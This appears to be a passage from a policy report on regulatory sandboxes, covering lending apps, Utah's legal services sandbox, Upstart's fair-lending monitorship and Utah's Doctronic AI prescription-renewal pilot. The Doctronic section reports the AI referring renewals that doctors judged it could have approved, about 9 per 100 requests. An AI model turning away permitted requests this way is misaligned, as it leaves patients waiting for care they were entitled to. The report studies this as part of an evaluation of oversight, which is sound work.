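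Lenders also report new loans to credit bureaus with a delay. They reported once a month until January 2025, then every fortnight, and since July 2026 on four dates a month. A borrower can still take several loans before any of them appears. One of Moneylife Foundation's clients opened six loans in a day. Lenders also approved loans for this client when dozens of earlier accounts were already visible, so the delay doesn't fully explain the lending.

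In August 2026 the RBI issued new debt collection rules for all the lenders it regulates, effective 1 January 2027. Hindustan Times' *No threats, abuses or social media harassment* (2026) reports that they prohibit threats, abuse and harassment on social media. According to TaxGuru, the RBI's detailed instructions previously applied mainly to banks and housing lenders, so the new rules also fill a gap for app-based lenders. Complaints may well rise in the months after the rules take effect as borrowers learn what collectors can't do, so the RBI would need to survey ordinary borrowers regularly to tell whether harassment had increased.

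## What sandboxes and no-action letters have measured

A regulatory sandbox is meant to supply evidence early, while a product has few customers and officials can still stop it. India's central bank, by contrast, wrote rules for lending apps after the apps had already made millions of loans. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) counted 73 sandboxes for financial technology in 57 countries. Researchers have mostly studied how the firms in them fared, and much less often what happened to the customers.

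### From application to exit

A firm first applies to the regulator. For one of its sandboxes, Lithuania's central bank asks whether a product is genuinely new, would benefit consumers, is ready for testing and needs real customers to test it. A regulator that accepts a firm may waive a rule, issue a restricted licence or promise not to enforce a requirement. In return, it usually limits how many customers the firm can serve or how much of their money it can hold, and the firm typically has to tell customers they are taking part in a test. Tests last between two weeks and two years. Afterwards, the firm may get a full licence, change its product or withdraw it, and the regulator may rewrite the rule for the whole market.

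PrivyID, an Indonesian company that verifies electronic signatures, went through all these stages. Indonesians couldn't yet legally sign credit card applications electronically, so the company applied to the central bank's sandbox in early 2019. Approval took six months. PrivyID and its partner banks then processed more than 50,000 applications over a year. Some customers couldn't find the link they needed to sign, so the company added facial recognition as another way to confirm their identity. PrivyID left the sandbox in August 2020 after completing its tests without a failed signature or application.

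The tests showed that the signatures worked, but not whether customers were better off when a bank could approve a credit card in 15 minutes instead of three to five days. In the Mexican study of online loans, about ten extra hours of waiting cut defaults by a fifth, so faster approval could plausibly have led to more bad debt, which a count of failed signatures wouldn't measure.

Limits on customer numbers also make harm harder to detect. Under an Australian scheme that the World Bank describes, firms could operate for up to a year without a licence if they stayed below 100 retail customers. If one customer in 200 suffers a severe loss, a test with 100 customers has a 61% chance of including no such case, and the regulator would need about 600 customers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A low cap protects the public during the test, but a clean result then provides very little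 evidence about rare harm.

### What evaluators counted

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) assessed its own sandbox in 2017. According to Allen, the FCA reported that firms were reaching the market sooner, finding finance more easily and testing more products. Part of its evidence on consumer protection was that it had worked with firms to design safeguards for each test, which doesn't show whether those safeguards worked.

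Giulio Cornelli and other economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, later studied UK sandbox firms' access to capital, survival and patents. As Allen reports, they found evidence that the sandbox helped young firms raise money and encouraged innovation. Investors may have felt less uncertain about the firms and their legal position, or they may have treated admission to the sandbox as a stamp of approval. Customers might treat it the same way and trust a product that is still being tested. The economists did not study harm to customers, and they cautioned that their results didn't necessarily mean that sandboxes were good for society overall.

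Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found evidence of positive externalities, benefits that spread beyond the firms taking part. But they too studied the industry rather than its customers.

The World Bank came closer to examining harm when it reported in 2020 that no jurisdiction had recorded a consumer complaint against a sandbox firm. But tests this small could easily produce no complaints even if a product were moderately dangerous. The World Bank suggested surveying customers after a test. CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* gives early results from a joint survey with the World Bank, in which almost 70% of 23 regulators with sandboxes had consumer safeguards in place and about seven did not.

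CGAP also used public information on nearly 100 firms in 12 sandboxes to identify whom their products were for. Fewer than 25% of the tests explicitly addressed barriers to financial inclusion or the needs of poor people. About 30% involved payments, and nearly as many involved exchanges, settlement systems and other services that customers mostly don't see. CGAP notes that the inclusion figure would be higher if it had counted every service that poor people might use. Still, most of the tests weren't aimed at vulnerable users, so they could not have shown how a product affects them.

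Brazil's central bank received 52 proposals for its first sandbox, which opened in December 2021, and authorised seven. Financial inclusion was one of its nine priority themes, but the successful applicants included large companies such as JP Morgan, Mercado Pago and the card issuer Itaucard. The bank considered factors such as compliance with the rules, innovation and fit with its own objectives when deciding whether a project should continue. It could also order changes if a firm managed risk badly, but neither decision required it to count harmed customers.

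One of the seven Brazilian projects, run by a company called Himov, involved a potentially vulnerable group. It offered older people loans secured on their homes. Borrowers made no regular repayments, so there were no missed payments to signal trouble, which might not appear until the loan fell due. At 1% interest a month, for example, a debt of 100,000 reais would grow to about 143,000 in three years and 330,000 in ten. The central bank had planned to end the tests in December 2022 and extended some to December 2024, but even that is too early to judge a loan of this kind.

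### What officials can learn from a test

A sandbox could still be worthwhile if it taught regulators how to write better rules. Allen doubts that it does, partly because firms volunteer and officials choose among them, which makes the participants unrepresentative. Officials learn nothing about firms that designed their products to follow existing law, or about firms that claim the law doesn't apply to them. An Indian lending app that planned to copy its customers' contact lists would probably not have applied to join a sandbox.

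Allen also argues that officials who run a sandbox are especially prone to "cognitive capture", adopting an industry's worldview because they get most of their information from that industry. The risk is greater when officials don't understand the technology well enough to challenge what a firm tells them. They may also be reluctant to share what they learn with other agencies if they want the firms in their sandbox to succeed.

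There is little evidence of poor information sharing. An international network of regulators tried to run tests across borders, but only two of 38 applicants reached live testing. Applicants had to meet the criteria of every country involved, so the low number may be due more to administrative requirements than to secrecy.

A Canadian example gives stronger support to Allen's case. The law professor Doug Sarro found that securities regulators kept using sandbox tools to oversee crypto trading platforms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. In effect, a temporary exemption had become a long-term arrangement. The test also hadn't given much early warning, because the regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional markets, or after consumers had suffered enough harm to attract public attention.

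Defenders reply that a controlled trial lets officials find problems before a product reaches everyone. Wolf-Georg Ringe, whose case for AI sandboxes Allen quotes, adds that working together helps regulators and firms write rules that balance innovation with safety. In the survey by CGAP and the World Bank, about 85% of regulators said a sandbox had helped them judge whether their rules were appropriate, and half said they had changed rules as a result of testing. But they were assessing their own programmes, and CGAP found little sign of formal rule changes in public information. It suggested the effects might be informal or take longer to appear.

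Defenders have firmer evidence from Malaysia, where the central bank let four firms test ways of checking a customer's identity remotely, then drafted rules to allow the practice more widely. This could help people who live far from a bank branch. The choice of firms probably mattered less than it would in a test of lending, because matching a face to an identity card by camera depends mostly on the technology. A few carefully chosen volunteers are an unreliable guide to whether other lenders would treat poor borrowers fairly under lighter rules, since that depends on the lender.

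Many firms may not need an exemption. The World Bank cites a survey in which regulators' innovation offices, which advise firms without relaxing any rules, had helped 2,163 firms, while sandboxes had helped 180. In Singapore, 75% of sandbox applications ended with the firm withdrawing or learning that it could go ahead without a sandbox. Some of the firms that withdrew may have given up, but the pattern suggests that the obstacle is often uncertainty about a rule, which advice can remove without reducing customer protection.

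Allen cites the legal scholars Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy, who argue that sandboxes make more sense in closed industries with little innovation. Legal services are a better fit than financial technology and AI, which already attract huge investment. The best-known legal sandbox also counted harm to clients.

### Utah's legal services sandbox

American states generally allow only lawyers to give legal advice or own law firms. Many people can't afford a lawyer, and in August 2020 the Utah Supreme Court began letting other providers apply to offer legal help. These included companies with non-lawyer owners, and some providers used trained staff or software for work reserved for lawyers. This programme is separate from the state's later AI pilots in health care.

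The court's Office of Legal Services Innovation classed providers as low, moderate or high innovation, according to how far they departed from ordinary practice. The level affected how often a provider had to report, and only moderate and high providers were subject to audits of the quality of their work. The court authorised only one high-innovation provider, which withdrew without serving anyone, so the sandbox offers no evidence about the most radical departures from normal rules.

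Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, report that the programme had delivered 76,216 services by January 2024. Clients had made 14 complaints, and nine of these involved one of the harms that the office regulates. The Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* lists three:

- an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result
- a failure to exercise legal rights "through ignorance or bad advice"
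- the purchase of an unnecessary or inappropriate legal service

Rates were higher in two earlier counts, from IAALS's *Data from Utah's Sandbox Shows Extraordinary Promise, Refutes Fears of Harm* and LawNext's *Comprehensive Study of Regulatory Reform Finds It Is Driving Substantial Innovation* (2022).

| Count | Services per complaint | Services per harm-related complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the programme (IAALS) | 1,000 | 1,500 |
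| June 2022 (LawNext) | 2,123 | Not given |
| January 2024 (Cornett and colleagues) | 5,444 | 8,468 |

The figure of 5,444 services per complaint is 76,216 services divided by 14 complaints. Cornett and colleagues give one complaint per 4,011 services, which would fit 19 complaints. Either way, complaints are rare and became rarer. Providers may have improved, but the type of work also changed, and clients may be less likely to complain about some kinds of work than others. Wills and other end-of-life planning were the most common service in 15 of the first 18 months with data, while business, immigration and military matters dominated later.

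IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver, designed the model on which Utah largely based its sandbox. Its early claim that the data refuted fears of harm rested on about 3,000 services and a handful of complaints. Cornett and Bednarz work at IAALS, so they were partly evaluating their own organisation's idea, but they acknowledge that the data on service quality are "extremely limited".

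### Harm that clients can't see

Complaints are a poor measure of harm because people may not know they have been harmed. The second harm on Utah's complaint form is losing a legal right through bad advice. If an adviser wrongly tells a tenant that she has no defence against eviction, she may move out without ever learning that she could have stayed, and so have no reason to complain. Someone with a badly drafted will may never find out either, because the mistake may emerge only after their death.

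Nine harm-related complaints could therefore fit very different levels of actual harm. If one service in 1,000 went seriously wrong, there were about 76 such failures, and roughly one in eight led to a complaint. At one in 100, there were about 762, and roughly one in 85 led to a complaint. Poorer clients are probably less able to get a second opinion, so the undercount may be worst for the people the programme was meant to help.

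It is also hard to tell whether sandbox clients did worse than other clients. LawNext reports that providers in Utah and a related programme in Arizona did not draw substantially more complaints than lawyers did. But according to Cornett and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks equivalent data on traditional legal services. Many people who used the sandbox might otherwise have had no lawyer, and for them the fair comparison is with having no help. Complaint data can't provide that comparison, because people who get no help have no provider to complain about.

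Audits are more useful because an experienced lawyer can recognise bad advice when a client can't. Utah's office conducted three, all at moderate-innovation providers. The audits found no evidence of material or substantial harm and rated the services at least satisfactory. This is encouraging, but 14 moderate-innovation providers had authorisation by January 2024, and three audits are too few to estimate the rate of harm across the programme. Lawyers could estimate it by checking a random sample of files from sandbox providers and ordinary firms, without knowing which were which.

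Another weakness is that lawyers, their employees or form-filling software with a lawyer involved delivered about 80% of the services. The low complaint rate is therefore mostly evidence about legal work under new business arrangements, and only partly about advice from people or machines without a law licence. It gives little support to a company that wants to offer legal advice from an AI system without human review.

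Utah's programme also had mixed success in reaching poor clients. LawNext reports that non-profits in the Utah sandbox were the only providers in either state that mainly served people on low incomes. The sandbox may have been essential to those non-profits, but most other providers served a broader market. Business services were the most common type from August 2022, and housing and rental cases dropped out of the published rankings that September.

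The court narrowed the programme twice. In March 2023 it began requiring providers to show that they could reach people whom the legal market served poorly. In September 2024 it specified that those people must be in Utah, and told existing providers that didn't meet the test to leave. It did this because some low-innovation providers were taking up a disproportionate share of the office's time, not because it had found that they harmed clients. Providers now have to demonstrate that they widen access, so future results should provide more evidence about vulnerable clients.

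However, those results may be harder to follow. The office stopped publishing detailed monthly reports after January 2024 and removed the old ones from its website in early 2025. It has since resumed posting monthly figures, but with fewer measures. The pilot is due to end in 2027, when the court will decide what to do next.

Utah's separate, general sandbox law has stricter reporting requirements. According to FindLaw, a firm leaving that sandbox must submit a report within 30 days that lists any harm to consumers, legal action and complaints. However, the firm reports on itself and can list only the harm it knows about.

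### Upstart's figures and the college test

Like the misinformed tenant, a rejected loan applicant cannot see how the decision should have gone, so complaints are unlikely to reveal whether an automated lender treats some groups unfairly. Upstart's no-action letter is the closest thing to a test of an exemption for AI meant to promote inclusion. The useful evidence about it came from people who examined the model's decisions.

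The best-known figures, 27% more approvals and 16% lower interest rates, came from Upstart's own simulations, which the CFPB published but did not replicate. The World Bank then presented these figures as findings from a CFPB report, and wrote that the tests had "allayed the regulator's concern over inherent bias" and shown that Upstart complied with lending law.

A rise in approvals can't show that a model is free of bias. Suppose a traditional model approves 400 of 1,000 white applicants and 300 of 1,000 Black applicants, and a new model approves 500 and 390. Total approvals rise by 27% and both groups gain, so the new model does widen access to loans. But Black applicants are still only 78% as likely as white applicants to be approved, up from 75% under the old model.

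In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested how Upstart's use of education data affected loan prices. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* reports that a sample graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, faced higher borrowing costs than a graduate of New York University. The group concluded that Upstart charged otherwise similar applicants more because of where they had studied, but Upstart disputed this.

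Changing only an applicant's college is a good way to test whether the college affects the price of a loan. But a test with a few invented applicants can't show how much real borrowers paid or how many were affected. It also can't show whether the price difference was unlawful, because a lender may argue that the college helps to predict repayment.

Democratic senators wrote to Upstart about the practice. In December 2020 the company agreed with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor. The most detailed public scrutiny of Upstart's lending came from this private agreement, which followed outside criticism, not from the no-action letter.

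Before the monitoring began, Upstart changed how its model used education. It stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance test scores and used graduates' average incomes instead. It also separated colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same racial group from all other colleges, and compared each college with the average for its own group. Suppose graduates earn $50,000 on average in the first group and $60,000 in the second. A college in the first group whose graduates earn $55,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a college in the second group whose graduates earn $66,000.

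### What the monitor found

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of the monitor's four public reports, found no quantitative evidence that any single variable in the model was a close stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age. The tests didn't cover combinations of variables that the model creates internally, so one of those could still be a stand-in.

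For approvals, however, the monitor found a statistically significant gap for Black applicants that was also large enough to matter in practice. One of its measures was the ratio in the example above, and it counted anything below 90% as large enough. Such gaps are common in credit models and don't by themselves show that a lender has broken the law. Under American fair lending law, a lender can justify a model that disadvantages one group if the model meets a legitimate business need and no less discriminatory alternative would also meet it.

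The monitor found some differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but they were too small to meet its standard for practical significance. The two advocacy groups' summaries slightly oversimplify this result. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) announced that there were no significant price disparities, and the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) says that the monitor didn't find pricing disparities.

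This doesn't show that the college test was wrong. The monitor looked for average differences between large groups of applicants, while the Student Borrower Protection Center compared similar people from different colleges. Upstart had also changed its treatment of colleges in the meantime. Relman Colfax took no position on the earlier test.

The monitor then searched for other versions of the model and found one that would probably have been workable and would have reduced the gap for Black applicants. The parties never agreed on how accurate such an alternative had to be.

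Suppose the existing model scores 80 for accuracy, with an uncertainty range of 78 to 82, and the fairer version scores 79. The monitor would treat the fairer version as accurate enough because 79 falls within that range. Upstart would instead measure the difference between the two scores directly. If both models predict outcomes for the same loans, chance affects their scores in similar ways, so a one-point difference could be real even though it is smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

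Upstart's statistical point is reasonable, but the monitor replied that a real difference can still be too small to matter. Some of the monitor's tests supported this. When it looked only at predicting default, the fairer model and the original performed almost identically. But Upstart's model also predicts early repayment, which affects how much investors earn. The company argued that it depends on outside lenders and investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. The monitor's estimates of how switching models would affect Upstart's business were mixed.

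The monitor accepted that a court might side with Upstart. But it warned that if a fairer model has to match the existing model's performance exactly, lenders may rarely or never adopt one, because developers have already tuned the existing model to maximize that performance. A lender could then test thoroughly for discrimination before every update without ever having to change a decision.

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including a stricter threshold for deciding when a gap should trigger a search for alternatives, but declined the one on accuracy. It had updated its model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor could recommend a method for future versions but not a specific replacement.

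The CFPB terminated Upstart's no-action letter in June 2022, before the monitoring ended. Upstart had requested the termination because it wanted to change its model without waiting for the Bureau to review the changes. It would therefore be very hard to tell whether any difference in Upstart's lending before and after that date came from the end of the letter or from changes to the model.

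## Supervised AI pilots in Utah health care

Upstart's outside monitor studied a model that was already deciding on loans. In Utah's health care pilots, doctors check an AI system's decisions from the first patient, initially before the decisions take effect. Doctronic's was the first of these pilots to renew prescriptions.

### What an agreement suspends

The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the head of the agency that regulates the activity must both sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For medical work, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. Together they can change how a state rule applies to one company's product, but only the legislature or a formal rulemaking can change the rule itself. Federal law still applies, although the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*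 (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

The first term can't exceed 12 months. The office says it may grant up to two 12-month extensions, but Doctronic's contract allows only one. Either the office or the company can end the arrangement at any time and for any reason.

Each month Doctronic must report how many renewals its AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints, along with a random sample of cases. It must also give the state a final report within 30 days of the contract's end, listing any harm to users and any lawsuits. State law also requires the office to audit companies while their agreements are in force.

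Companies must either insure themselves against malpractice claims involving the AI or show that they can pay such claims from their own funds. Doctronic has bought a policy that explicitly covers its system, according to Medical Economics (2026).

Patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service made that right look nearly worthless. In a May 2026 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted that, under the terms, the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. According to Nonalgorithmic, researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine at the end of August still reported a cap on damages and mandatory individual arbitration. The office now says that companies may not broadly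 disclaim liability for medical harm. A court might have refused to enforce the old terms, but a patient who believed them might never have called a lawyer.

The state's description of doctors' responsibility also differs from the contract. The office says that a licensed physician's name is on every prescription and that the licensing standards for those physicians are "untouched". But in Doctronic's contract, the licensing division promises not to discipline a clinician who merely serves as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. A patient could still sue that clinician, but the clinician's licence would not be at risk, which removes one of the usual reasons to be careful about prescriptions issued in their name. The promise matters most in the later phases, when the AI can send a renewal before a doctor reviews it.

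### How the AI handles a renewal

Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, argue that "the status quo is the biggest risk". In a blog post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*, they wrote that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. But faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Pavelle attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. That would be 37,500 deaths, but it includes people who can't afford the drug itself.

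Doctronic's proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets out these steps:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient sends a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. The system looks up the patient's prescriptions in Surescripts, a national prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor.
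4. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves a renewal. If they raise a safety concern or the case is complex, it passes the request to a doctor licensed in Utah.
6. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

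The patient can ask for a human at any point, and must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

Most of the medical information in this process comes from the patient. Surescripts shows which prescriptions someone has filled, but not their test results or their doctor's notes. Researchers wrote in JAMA Internal Medicine, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For example, a patient who doesn't know their kidneys are failing can't tell the AI about it.

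The office considered requiring access to each patient's health record or, failing that, a free video visit with a clinician. It worried that this requirement would exclude people with no regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their record or book a visit, and ask those who decline why.

The office defended this choice partly by saying that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is the weakest part of its argument, because the list includes levothyroxine for thyroid disease and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, and Nonalgorithmic points out that patients need blood tests to use either safely. The office's own memo proposes that patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, have a recent blood test on file. A strict records rule would hurt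 people without a regular doctor most, but they are also the least likely to have had these tests.

The original list had about 190 drugs, including contraceptives and treatments for asthma, diabetes, depression and high cholesterol. It left out injections and controlled substances, which are drugs such as opioids that the law restricts because people may misuse them. The state later removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

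For blood thinners, the memo proposed questions about bleeding before every renewal, a doctor's visit at around 90 days, and current laboratory results on file. The office's published summary of contract changes mentions the two deleted drugs but not these checks or the new approach to health records. The office may have imposed them another way, since its director can approve changes to Doctronic's protocol in writing.

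### From full review to sampling

Before the launch, the state had little evidence about how well the AI handled renewals. Doctronic gave the state a study of 500 urgent care consultations, which both of the company's founders co-wrote. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. But an urgent care doctor usually treats a new problem, while the main risk in a renewal is that something has changed since the last prescription.

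Doctronic therefore proposed to start with close supervision. Doctors would review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reached a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards. From then on, they would check 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state has since tightened the first step. Doctors must now review 250 renewals in each group of drugs, and the office must give its approval, before that group can move to the next step. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of mostly common blood pressure pills could have ended advance review for blood thinners, even if doctors had reviewed very few blood thinner renewals. The original drug list uses at least nine categories, so if the groups match them, doctors will review at least 2,250 renewals in advance. Even so, 250 renewals per group is a small sample for detecting a rare error.

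Sources disagree about the second phase. The contract calls for doctors to review all of the next 1,000 renewals, but *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note from the law firm Dinsmore, describes a move straight to random checks of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare also gives 10% for the second phase.

### The first five months

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. The table converts its percentages into numbers per 100 requests.

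| What happened | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **72** |
| First doctor agreed | About 66 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but a second found the renewal appropriate | About 4 |
| Neither doctor agreed | About 2 |
| **AI passed the request to a doctor** | **28** |
| Doctor agreed that this was right | About 19 |
| Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | About 9 |

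The first doctor agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew prescriptions, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. Doctors agreed with only 69% of its decisions not to renew. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state wrote in its data sheet that this overcaution was appropriate for a new system and that the office wasn't "rushing" to reduce it.

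Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases behind these percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the AI had recommended 100 renewals, a 91% rate would mean nine objections, and a few more or fewer would noticeably change that rate.

The 97% figure is inflated because second doctors reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected, so their reviews could only raise the agreement rate. They would probably have objected to some of the renewals that the first doctors approved. The 91% figure is a better guide, but it doesn't measure the AI's accuracy, because doctors also disagree with one another about ordinary renewals.

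The doctors who made these judgements worked for Doctronic, which needed good results to advance to the next phase. They may have judged fairly, but the state needs outside reviewers to confirm that. The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so if a patient forgot to mention a new medicine, the AI and the doctor could agree on a dangerous renewal.

Agreement with a doctor also doesn't show whether patients' health improved. The pilot is meant to help people stay on their medicines, and when it launched, the Utah Department of Commerce said it would track adherence, access, safety and cost. About three months later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits and had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

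The results also don't test how the AI performs alone. A doctor reviewed the AI's recommendations before they took effect, so the absence of serious harm is evidence about the two working together. For every 100 requests, the AI recommended about two renewals that neither doctor accepted. Without advance review, these would have gone to the pharmacy and been filled unless a pharmacist stopped them. Many might have been harmless, but the reviews can't show how many.

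The same state update reported no serious safety incidents. When doctors and the AI disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as no worse than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that its safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

According to Nonalgorithmic, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later figures for January to September, which the radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. This is hard to reconcile with a 72% approval rate unless many requests ended before the AI made a recommendation, for example because the drug wasn't on the list or the patient couldn't pass the identity check. If people without a suitable phone or identity document dropped out most often, the service would be missing some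 of the patients it was meant to reach.

In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. If doctors reviewed only the renewals that the AI completed, those 13 were at least 2% of the reviewed renewals, close to the share in the first five months. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. In November, ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing the company's figures for the state.

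### The medical board's objections

Eleven of the medical board's 14 members signed its April 2026 letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a clinical judgement and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It also accused the state of letting "financial motivations" override patient safety.

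Officials refused the next day. Their main reason, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), was that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. They said several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and they denied having any interest in a company's profits. They invited the board to help review the data and future proposals, but complained that its members had drafted the letter outside a public meeting.

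This was a good answer about the pilot as it stood in April, when the first phase supplied the clinical judgement that the board wanted. It was a weaker answer about the later phases, when a doctor would review cases afterwards or not at all, and the board's objection applies mainly to those. The state replied that each phase would begin only if the previous one proved safe, but results from a phase in which a doctor checks every case don't establish that the AI would be safe without that check.

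The board offered no evidence that ordinary renewals get the reassessment it described. In a memo dated two weeks later, the office said that clinicians covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. But the office conceded that a pharmacist talks to the patient in person and may know their history. It also acknowledged that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot mainly treats.

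Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) argued that officials couldn't safely treat renewal as low-risk administrative work. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher whose commentary TechTarget summarises, warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a system after its adoption and the changes get less scrutiny than the original system did.

Doctronic has already discussed such changes. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors had found it too cautious. Pavelle hopes to add drugs such as GLP-1s, which are often injected to treat diabetes and obesity. More approvals would help patients whom the AI now turns away for no good reason. But the first five months of results would then come from a more cautious system than the one patients were using, so doctors would need to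 check the new version before its release too.

### Later pilots

The office and the medical board have since set up a joint working group that reviews proposals before the state approves them. Outside evaluators will also vet new proposals. In October, Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state was adding pilots in prescription renewal, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's experiment.

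Nolla Health's acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the AI can start a treatment. WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) describes it as the first state-regulated path for an AI system to issue initial prescriptions, with doctors still reviewing every case. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* notes that Utah had earlier signed agreements with ElizaChat, a mental health app for schools, and Dentacor, whose system helps diagnose dental conditions.

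The newer agreements set numerical pass marks. Doctronic's original contract listed the AI's agreement with doctors as a measure but gave no figure. The table compares that contract with those of Nolla and Legion Health, a company whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. Legion's terms come from a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
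|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams or gels |
| Review before a prescription goes out | First 250 in each drug group | First 250 requests | Every case, by two doctors |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the original contract | Above 98% | At least 95%, with no missed safety stops |
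| Next stage | Doctors review 1,000 cases afterwards | Doctors review 1,000 cases afterwards, with agreement above 99% | Doctors review cases weekly |

Doctronic's first-doctor rate of 91% would miss both pass marks, while its 97% rate would meet Nolla's but not Legion's. How strict a pass mark is therefore depends on how agreement is counted. A company can also raise its rate by letting the AI approve only the easiest cases. This is safe, but patients with harder cases still have to wait for a doctor, so the state also needs to know what share of requests the AI completes.

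Nolla must report a serious adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors must then resume reviewing every case. Its AI can't treat anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Legion's AI must pass a patient to a human at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. These limits protect some of the patients the AI could hurt most, but the pilots will produce little evidence about those patients as a result. The state justified Legion's agreement by saying that as many as 500,000 residents lack adequate mental health care, but those with the most dangerous symptoms will still need a human clinician and may not find one nearby.

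The first 12 months of Doctronic's pilot ended in October 2026. The office said in its published answers that continuing would require a new decision, but those answers don't include one. Nonalgorithmic wrote on 1 December that the pilot was still running under an agreement, which suggests the state had extended it.

### The November 2026 draft law

On 24 November the office and a state legislator posted draft language for a law on clinical AI. Besides the partial protection from malpractice claims for clinicians, it would define what counts as a doctor's review. In a *meaningful review*, a licensed clinician would have to judge each output for the patient it concerns before that patient receives it, with the power to change or reject it. Nonalgorithmic lists five practices that would not count:

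- checking only a sample of outputs
- checking an output only once the patient has received it
- making sure merely that the software worked or that someone filled in every box on a form
- letting an output go ahead unless a clinician stops it
- giving a clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge each one

By this definition, the second and third phases of Doctronic's pilot lack meaningful review, because doctors would check the AI's work afterwards or check only a sample of it. The draft would allow such systems to operate in Utah only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, which could not waive malpractice liability.

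The draft would also make it clearer whom an injured patient can sue. The researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine had complained that automated renewal spreads responsibility among the developer, a contracted doctor, the state, the pharmacy and the patient. If a system acts before a clinician has reviewed its output, the draft would treat the developer, and anyone else who can configure the system or switch it off, as a health care provider. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, which would matter most to someone who can't afford to pursue several companies.

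The office prepared the text for the 2027 legislative session and says it is "not set in stone". If it passes in this form, doctors' review in even the first phase of a pilot like Doctronic's might not qualify as meaningful. Doctors in that phase check each renewal in advance, but if they see only what the AI has gathered, they may have too little information to judge it.

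## What is known about mental health chatbots offered as access to care

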